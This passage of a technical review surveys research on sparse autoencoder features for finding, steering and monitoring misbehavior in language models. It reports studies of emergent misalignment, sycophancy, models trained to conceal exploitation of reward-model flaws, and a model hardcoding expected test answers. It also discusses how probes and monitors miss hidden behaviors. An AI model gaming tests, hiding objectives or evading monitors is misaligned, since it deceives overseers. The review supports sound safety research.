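Subtracting the weakened assistant features from the original model often caused little misalignment, whereas steering with the persona features could both cause and reduce it. OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. The same asymmetry could arise if the assistant features are redundant, because the others would make up for the loss of one. The experiments steered with one feature at a time, so they can't rule this out.

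A team with only the misaligned model could easily miss such features. A feature that is already weak scores low on ablation, and it also scores low on attribution if the reference value comes from the same model. Taking the reference value from the original model would avoid this, but the team would need access to that model.

### Shortlisting by attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing objected that ranking features by change in strength requires a second, closely related model for comparison, and that the features that change most may not cause the behavior. In their December 2025 study, they instead ranked features by the difference in attribution between a bad and a good completion of the same prompt, both sampled from a single misbehaving model.

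The feature activations come from the prompt, which is the same for both completions, so a feature's attributions can differ only because of the gradients. Suppose a feature for medical questions is 4 units above its average, and each unit raises the log probability of both completions by 0.5. Its attribution is 2 for each completion, so the difference is zero. A feature for provocation is only 1 unit above its average, but each unit raises the log probability of the bad completion by 1.5 and lowers that of the good one by 0.5. The difference is 2, so this feature ranks higher despite being weaker.

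They tried this on two misbehaviors. For emergent misalignment, they used 35 pairs of completions from a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. For undesirable validation, they used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They took the top 100 features by attribution and, for comparison, the top 100 by difference in strength between the misbehaving model and a separate aligned one. They subtracted each feature from the misbehaving model, added it to the aligned model, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. They also steered with random features to estimate the effects expected by chance.

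In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the model toward or away from the misbehavior, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report a significance test for the difference.

The same feature ranked first by attribution for both misbehaviors. It also had the strongest steering effect of any feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 summarized the feature's top examples as "long-form political argumentation", but described the text produced by steering with the feature as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore call it the "provocative" feature.

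They find it surprising that one feature causes both malicious answers and excessive agreement. The feature may make the model's writing more extreme in general, and a grader could easily count an extreme answer as malicious in one test and as excessive agreement in the other. The feature would then still cause both scores, but it would reveal less about what the two misbehaviors have in common.

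### What the comparison leaves open

The strength ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking used examples of good and bad completions from one model, so some of attribution's advantage may come from the examples. A fairer comparison would test attribution against a ranking of features by how much their strength differs between those good and bad completions.

Guo and colleagues compared methods for choosing features on the same prompts. In most combinations of model and task, ablating a set of features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than ablating a set chosen by the difference in average strength between two classes of prompts. This is some evidence that gradients help in choosing features, although the tasks were simple, such as naming capitals.

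Another limitation is that steering was the only test. Steering measures what a feature can do, while attribution estimates what it did. Even negative steering can go further than removing the feature. If a feature has a strength of 2 and a researcher subtracts 10 units of its direction, the activation ends up 8 units past the point where the feature is absent, which could suppress a behavior the feature never caused.

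Ablation avoids this problem. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), an Anthropic Fellows Program project that partially replicated the June study, tested ablation on versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. It started with the 200 features whose directions best matched the shift in average activation and narrowed them to ten per model using labels and steering tests. Zero-ablating the ten left the text coherent and made misaligned answers much less common, but didn't eliminate them. Other features, other layers or the part of the activation that the SAE misses may account for the rest.

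The replication also suggests that a feature growing stronger during fine-tuning is not reliable evidence that it contributes to misbehavior. The misalignment features strengthened most in models trained on bad advice, but they also strengthened a surprising amount in models trained on good advice. Fine-tuning evidently shifts some features whether or not it makes the model misbehave.

The replication didn't use attribution, so it doesn't show whether the December result would hold outside OpenAI. Both of OpenAI's studies also dealt with fairly easy cases. Wang and colleagues note that they already knew the misbehavior, could easily reproduce and grade it, and were studying brief, narrow fine-tuning that probably left the relevant features among the most changed. Broader training would change many more features for unrelated reasons. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the strength ranking to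 find even fewer causes then, increasing attribution's advantage, but they didn't test this.

### Steering at a useful dose

A feature that causes a misbehavior may still be a poor way to suppress it. OpenAI's limit of 10% incoherent answers is reasonable in an experiment, but few developers would accept it in a product. The assistant persona feature stands out because it worked with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

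In a 2024 study, Anthropic found a "steering sweet spot" between −5 and 5 on its scale, where steering didn't reduce the model's capabilities. The range was the same for every feature it tested. Later researchers haven't relied on a common range. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, tried 20 steering strengths for each feature and chose the best one, because they didn't expect all features to need the same strength.

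The same raw dose is also a larger change in some models than in others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the average activation length at the layers they steered was 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding 100 units of a feature would be 6% of the average length in Qwen but nearly three times it in Llama. Stating the dose as a fraction of activation length, as OpenAI does, makes results much easier to compare.

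A large steering dose can damage the text whatever its direction, so steering tests need random directions as a control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this control to investigate the tomato soup recipe full of codes. When they subtracted three features together, that kind of damage appeared in about 10% of replies. It appeared in only 0.25% of 2,400 replies when they used 50 random directions at a dose that distorted the activation equally. The loss of content therefore depended on the features' directions. But the random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so some of the harm came from the size of the edit.

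Attribution can't replace these measurements, because its estimates become unreliable at large doses. This is also a reason to shortlist a hundred features instead of relying only on the top-ranked one.

### Side effects that ability tests miss

Developers often check for side effects with tests of general ability, but several studies from 2026 found that steering can change a model's safety without lowering its scores on those tests. The studies mostly steered with vectors computed from contrasting examples, rather than with SAE features. Since both methods add a direction to the activation, steering with features probably carries the same risk.

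*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors changed how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded, with larger effects in larger models. The vectors interfered with the direction involved in refusing requests. Removing the interfering component reduced the problem but didn't fully restore the original level of safety. Steering also made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

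In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), steering raised the success rate of every type of jailbreak tested, whichever behavior the vector targeted. A learned correction reduced this increase, while scores on knowledge, mathematics and instruction following mostly stayed within a few points of those with the uncorrected vectors. The vectors' unsafe component therefore appears to be partly separate from the useful one.

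Side effects can also make a model look safer. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) studied steering models during fine-tuning to keep them from acquiring unwanted traits. Steering aimed at hallucination lowered the success rate of attacks on the HarmBench safety test by 39–85 percentage points in all three models, far more than it reduced hallucination. Steering aimed at sycophancy caused small changes whose direction depended on the model and the safety test. Coherence and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed essentially the same throughout, so a developer checking only those two measures would have missed a major change in how the models handled harmful requests.

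### Stability across prompts

Steering that works on the test prompts may also fail on others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would be reliable before steering with them. The study covered 300 features in each of four models and gave each feature two scores:

- Stability is the average cosine between the change in logits in each context and the average change over all contexts. A feature with the same effect everywhere scores 1.
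- Collateral spread is the number of later features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in logits.

Simple statistics, such as how many other features have similar directions, predicted these scores better than firing rate or strength did. Features that Duan predicted to be clean performed better in new contexts, but the improvement varied by model. Stability and collateral spread both improved in GPT-2, while only stability clearly improved in Pythia-70M and only collateral spread did in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-2B showed a partial improvement in collateral spread. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a team would need to steer with a sample of its own model's features before it could predict how the rest would score.

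The scores have some drawbacks for choosing a treatment. The screening test ignored the cosine's sign, so a feature that reversed its effect in some contexts could still count as stable. Collateral spread includes both harmful changes in later features and changes that help produce the intended effect. The dose was also small: 1 unit, or about 3% of the activation length that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured at a nearby layer of Llama's chat version. OpenAI's standard dose was 40%, and a feature that is clean at 3% may not be clean at 40%.

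### Simpler ways to change behavior

Steering with SAE features also competes with prompting and fine-tuning. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. For each concept and steering method, they tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then tested the best one on five other instructions. The overall score is the harmonic mean of AxBench's three ratings, so a text that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

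| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature matched by label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.157 |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept. Difference in means is a simpler method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This method beat the SAE feature in about 59% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

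The last row of the table uses the feature that best separated labeled texts with the concept from those without it. This choice improved detection, raising the chance that a text with the concept would score above one without it from 0.695 to 0.917. It didn't make steering the model's behavior more effective.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the SAE features' low scores, and the replies support this. Arad and colleagues got much better results by filtering features by output score, and Jørgensen and Hansen came close to LoRA's performance with labels from Stack Exchange tags.

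That second comparison favors the features, however, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested them on simpler concepts than the original AxBench concepts used for LoRA's published score. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, and LoRA probably would have too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one dose for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the dose separately for each concept, so individual doses probably explain little of the improvement. AxBench may also underrate some features, since Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that matched the intended concept but got a concept score of zero. Even so, they don't recommend steering for products. They call it an exercise in "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature does.

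AxBench measures how well a method adds a named concept, so Wang and colleagues provide a more relevant comparison for suppressing a misbehavior. A model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered this to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Neither required finding a feature, though some other misbehaviors hadn't returned to their original rates after 180 training steps.

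Steering doesn't require an SAE either. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who computed the difference in average activation between misaligned and aligned completions. Adding this single direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many misaligned models more aligned. A team with examples of both kinds of completion can try this in an afternoon. In OpenAI's study, the SAE added a set of separate hypotheses, such as toxic characters and sarcastic advice, which Wang and colleagues say they reached faster than with simpler methods.

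Features sometimes provide no remedy. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a model that made errors even though its activations represented the relevant information almost perfectly. The SAE test raised hazard features to their average strength on cases the model had handled correctly, or to twice that average. The study's mechanistic methods failed to correct the errors.

### An order of work

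For a team that still wants to find the features behind a misbehavior, the evidence supports this order:

1. *Shortlist by attribution.* Sample good and bad completions of the same prompts from the misbehaving model, and take the top hundred or so features. If an earlier, well-behaved version exists, add the features that have weakened most since then.
2. *Confirm by intervention.* Ablate the candidates on prompts that trigger the misbehavior, in groups as well as singly, to find out whether they cause it. If the plan is to steer, test each one at the intended dose on new prompts, with random directions at the same dose for comparison. Include a prompt and a short round of fine-tuning among the alternatives.
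3. *Check side effects.* Test unrelated tasks, the variety of the text, and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.
4. *Label the features that remain.* Use the text they produce under steering as well as the text that makes them fire.

The first step has the least direct support, since the evidence on actual misbehavior comes from two cases at one company. Later tests can rule out a bad candidate, but a feature wrongly left off the list is hard to notice because it is never tested. A team with enough compute could reduce this risk by also testing some features from a strength ranking.

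Labeling comes last because labels written from top examples could have led researchers to exclude both the provocative feature and the assistant persona feature before testing them. A May 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests also basing a feature's label on which later features it promotes or suppresses. It describes two features that both appear to represent "green" but act on completely different later features. Giving a language model information about these effects on later features made it modestly better at predicting which of several features would have a steering effect on a given prompt.

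## Monitoring for known hazards and searching for unknown ones

A team that has diagnosed a misbehavior will usually want to know when it happens again. A monitor has to separate bad cases from good ones on unlabeled text, but it doesn't have to explain the behavior, so a feature with no influence on the output can still be the best one to monitor. Looking for unknown hazards is harder because there are no examples to rank features by. A claim that a model has no such hazards depends on what the learned features leave out.

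### SAE features as detectors

The standard monitor is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labeled examples. An SAE probe uses the strengths of a few features instead. The argument for it is that a probe using only a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, so it should work better on new data.

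Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this argument on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they ranked the features of Gemma-2-9B by how much their average strength differed between the two classes, then fitted a probe to the top 16 or 128. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

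They then simulated a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on fresh test data was slightly lower than without that option. SAE probes didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they didn't beat ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

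On eight tasks with altered test data, SAE probes often did worse than plain ones. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature fires on the English phrase but not on the French one. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

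An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's maximum strength over the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they repeated their test with maximum strengths on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat last-token plain probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time against plain probes that could also combine information from all the tokens, so much of their apparent advantage had come from using more of the prompt.

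Better reconstruction didn't help much either. Among eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones made slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. A post about the same work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an experiment closer to real monitoring. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, and others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The hardest test used datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

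A plain probe reached an AUC of 0.999 even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite and give several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, or the SAE may have failed to learn some of the directions involved. Accidental patterns can also have their own features, in which case keeping a probe small doesn't favor the real signal. They couldn't tell which explanation was right, but the result was one reason the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

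The comparison slightly favors the plain probe, because SAE features had helped to clean the data. A feature that fired on question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before training either kind of probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. A feature that fires mainly on periods reached an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period. They could also find this flaw with a plain probe by running it over a large text collection and looking at where it scored highest. The SAE's advantage in finding such flaws is convenience, since its features already have labels and example texts.

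Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data, so they may underestimate how well SAE probes work in real use. Many of the 113 tasks fit that description, but both studies also tested SAE probes on data that differed from the training data, and the probes did worse there.

A monitor with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless prompts will raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful prompt.

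### What a probe can still read after reconstruction

Smith and colleagues also trained plain probes on the SAE's reconstructions to see whether they kept the information about harmful intent. On prompts like those in training, the AUC was only 0.002 lower than with the original activations. On the new datasets and jailbreaks, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the SAE trained further on chat, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed nearly all of this loss.

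Squared error can't reveal such a loss, but the method in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* trains an SAE to reduce it. Let X be a table of activations with one row per token, and let c be a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. For any list of target values y, the best probe's predictions are P(X)y, where

P(X) = X(XᵀX + cI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The same formula applied to the reconstructions X̂ gives the predictions of a probe fitted to those. The information lost for the target y is then

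‖P(X)y − P(X̂)y‖²

The method adds an average of this quantity over random targets, relative to the size of the original predictions, to the usual squared error.

In a simplified case, a reconstruction may keep only a fixed number of directions, and the activations have a total squared length s along a given direction. Dropping that direction adds s to the squared error but only (s/(s + c))², which never exceeds 1, to the loss of readable information. With c = 1, dropping a direction with s = 100 adds 25 times as much squared error as dropping one with s = 4. The losses of readable information are 0.98 and 0.64, so the weaker direction is about two-thirds as valuable by that measure.

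The weaker direction still ranks second. To reverse the order, a developer has to give extra weight to targets that depend on it. Doubling their weight raises the direction's score to 1.28. This suits known hazards, because a developer who can name them can specify what the SAE should preserve. On artificial data, giving extra weight to a chosen family of targets cut their median information loss by 25% without measurably worsening reconstruction.

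With random targets, the method reduced the loss of readable information in GPT-2 by 10.6–11.4% at essentially the same squared error, although the ordinary SAE was clearly better for 9–10% of the targets tested. The method also didn't make single features better detectors. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five features had a slightly lower AUC with the new method, by about 0.004. The method therefore helps a monitor that reads the whole reconstruction, but there is no sign that it helps one built from a few top-ranked features.

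### Should a detector read causes?

A monitor can be accurate without reading anything that affects the model's behavior. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for this by removing the information a probe uses and measuring how the model's performance changes. The main lesson, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Decodability is Not Causality*, is that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information the probe reads. They add that the removal must be complete and must not damage anything else. If a second copy of the information remains, a property the model depends on can look unused. If the removal damages other information, an unused property can look important.

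Tiwari and colleagues asked a finer question about a probe whose direction does affect behavior: do the features best aligned with that direction carry its effect? They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly and gave it factual statements to judge as true or false. The probe was a published "truth direction", which separated true from false statements on these prompts with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at the same layer in two ways:

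- Alignment with the probe is the absolute value of w·d, where w is the probe's list of weights and d is the feature's direction.
- Output sensitivity is the average absolute gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False" with respect to the feature's strength.

The two lists shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap was between 11% and 14% for every list length tested, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.10.

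Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features while keeping the remainder. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the flips didn't come from broken output. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

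Another comparison used 16 features per group and averaged five runs. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own output.

| What was removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features chosen to reproduce the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
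| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Alignment depends only on a feature's direction, so a feature can score high without ever firing on these prompts. Such a feature adds nothing to the probe's output, and ablating it has no effect. The 16 features in the second row were chosen by strength as well as alignment, without any information about the model's answers, yet removing them flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. In this study, then, the features that drive the probe's output do affect behavior, and the figure for aligned features is low because alignment ignores strength. Tiwari and colleagues accept this limit on their conclusion.

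Ranking by gradient has the same weakness, which probably explains why those features did no better. Attribution also accounts for activation strength, so it would have been a fairer choice, but they didn't test it.

Even ablating the causal features didn't make the model honest. Across 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features controlled which word the model gave. The study covers only one probe at one layer of one model.

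For some monitors, a feature that detects dangerous requests is useful even if the model's reply doesn't depend on it. Smith and colleagues wanted to know what the user intended, and they labeled a request "harmful" whether or not the model complied. Their plain probe performed almost perfectly on new jailbreaks, although nobody had selected it for causal influence.

The case for monitoring features that cause a behavior is stronger when the monitor has to catch the model's own misbehavior and the model will keep changing. Suppose a monitor for deception relies on a feature for hedged phrasing because the model happened to hedge when it lied. Training the model to write more directly could make the monitor miss lies without reducing the lying. If the monitor instead relied on a feature that the lying depended on, suppressing that feature should also reduce the lying.

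That protection is incomplete because a model with a redundant mechanism can lose one causal feature and still misbehave through another. The effects of causal features can also vary with context, as Hoang and colleagues found. A sensible policy is to choose the monitor by its accuracy on deliberately altered data and retest it after each round of training. Ablating the features that contribute most to the monitor's score is a useful extra check. If the model's behavior doesn't change, the monitor may be relying on a side effect that later training could remove.

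### Auditing without a known misbehavior

When auditors have no known misbehavior to investigate, they can browse features by label, by how much each one changed between versions of a model, or by how strongly it activates on suspicious prompts.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

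Prompting also revealed the objective, so its discovery can't be attributed to SAEs alone. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that having the original model write the user's next message exposed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, while text that described the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. The SAE in the original study had also been trained on the documents that taught the model about the flaws, which may have made relevant features easier to find.

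The replication used Llama 3.3 70B and a public SAE without that advantage. Both prompting methods failed after the model had been trained to keep its secret. The researchers summed each feature's strength at the start of the assistant's turn across all prompts from one training stage, and examined the top 20. One feature fired wherever the model exploited a flaw, such as by adding needless decimals, recommending movies or urging people to vote.

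In the original Llama, the feature fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also on discussions of machine learning, so an auditor browsing by label would probably have skipped it. It looked suspicious only once someone checked where it fired in the altered model. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. They also didn't ablate it or steer with it, so its role in the behavior is unknown.

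AuditBench repeats this kind of test on a larger scale. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, using one additional tool at a time, and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
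|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat plus automated prefilling of answers | 51.6% |
| Chat plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model. It ran 50 general questions through the model, listed the 50 strongest features at each token, and kept the tokens where those features shared a theme. Ranking features by strength can reveal a hidden behavior only if the prompts activate that behavior's features. One hidden behavior was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. General questions would rarely trigger it, and neither the SAE tool nor any other tool that looked inside the model helped find it. Having the model write user messages worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

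The SAE did help with models that were skeptical of AI regulation. For one of these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features about AI governance helped it choose questions. But automated prefilling and text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so the features weren't essential.

In another case, the SAE provided good evidence but the agent failed to use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for that kind of cheating. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, which is far from the best model available in late 2026, might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect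 such gaps to narrow as agents improve. They also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a hazard that develops gradually, which would make real audits harder.

People who browse features also need to understand most of the ones they see, which the average label score doesn't measure. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme dictionary in which nearly all features detect specific pairs of words, while a small group of incomprehensible features does all the reconstruction. Its average label score would be excellent, but an auditor reading the features that fire on a transcript would keep seeing the incomprehensible ones. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's label score by how often it fires.

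Examining only what changed between two versions of a model reduces the work. Anthropic compares this to reviewing a software update, where programmers read the 50 lines that changed rather than all million. One method trains a crosscoder on both models at once. Another, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, continues training an SAE on activations and data from each model and looks for differences. Neither method can single out a hazard that both versions share. Many changes are also harmless. In the replication of OpenAI's work on misaligned personas, features linked to misalignment also grew stronger in models trained on good advice.

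### How system cards chose their features

System cards are reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards have used several of these rankings, depending on what its researchers already suspected.

A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes using contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features in Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that such workarounds have had varying degrees of success. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers changes in internal representations during training. It also describes experiments that inhibited representations of "evaluation awareness", the model's recognition that it is being tested, and measured the effects in scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior.

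The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview and used gradient attribution to find causally important features. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, lists feature labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

To use contrasting prompts or attribution, someone must first choose a contrast or pick an action in a transcript to explain. These methods are good for investigating behavior that other tests have found, for example by shortlisting features that may cause a known misbehavior. Of the approaches in these cards, only the comparison across training could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for, and a person would still have to recognize the change as a problem.

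### Ruling hazards out

A developer might want to claim that a model contains nothing dangerous because an audit of its features found nothing dangerous. Reconstruction fidelity matters more for this claim than for any other use, because the audit can't cover the part of the model's activations that the features fail to reconstruct.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* estimates how much of the remainder a bigger dictionary could remove. For SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 features firing per token, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) followed the curve

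FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of features. The curve gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. Another 64-fold increase, to 67 million, would bring it only to about 19.5%, and no number of features would take it below 18.6%.

About 12.2 points of that floor are nonlinear error, the part that neither the reconstruction nor any linear function of the activation accounts for. It stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. When new SAEs were trained separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, they reconstructed the nonlinear part less well, and the features they learned from it were harder to label. A better method of choosing strengths for the same directions reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Allowing more features to fire per token reduced the nonlinear part but made the representation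 less sparse.

An auditor can't assume that the nonlinear part of the error is harmless distortion introduced by the SAE. When the researchers added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, it recovered a share of the model's lost performance roughly proportional to its size, so the nonlinear part affects predictions about as much for its size as the rest does. These figures come from one layer and assume that the trend continues. In some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat with larger dictionaries.

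A larger dictionary also isn't an independent check on a smaller one, because both reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly. On suspicious transcripts, auditors should therefore look at the tokens with the largest reconstruction errors as well as the strongest features. When Ameisen and colleagues studied the scrambled malware request, these errors hid the source of the refusal.

A low FVU wouldn't be enough either, even without the distortion that a single dominant direction can cause. Suppose a hazard appears on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the average variance when it does. An SAE that misses it completely has an FVU only 0.000001 higher than one that captures it perfectly, which is too small a difference to notice.

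A developer can test more directly for hazards they can name by training one probe on the original activations and another on the reconstructions, then comparing the two on altered data, as Smith and colleagues did for harmful intent. If the probe on the reconstructions does worse, the features have lost information about the hazard. A probe trained on the remainder, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, is harder to interpret because the remainder depends on the whole activation and can contain traces of things the features also capture.

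Auditors cannot train a probe for an unknown hazard because they have no examples of it, and an audit is also limited by the text it covers. If a hazard does not appear in n representative prompts, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of all such prompts. To claim that it affects fewer than one prompt in a million, the auditor would need about three million prompts without an occurrence and a method that would have recognized the hazard if it had appeared.
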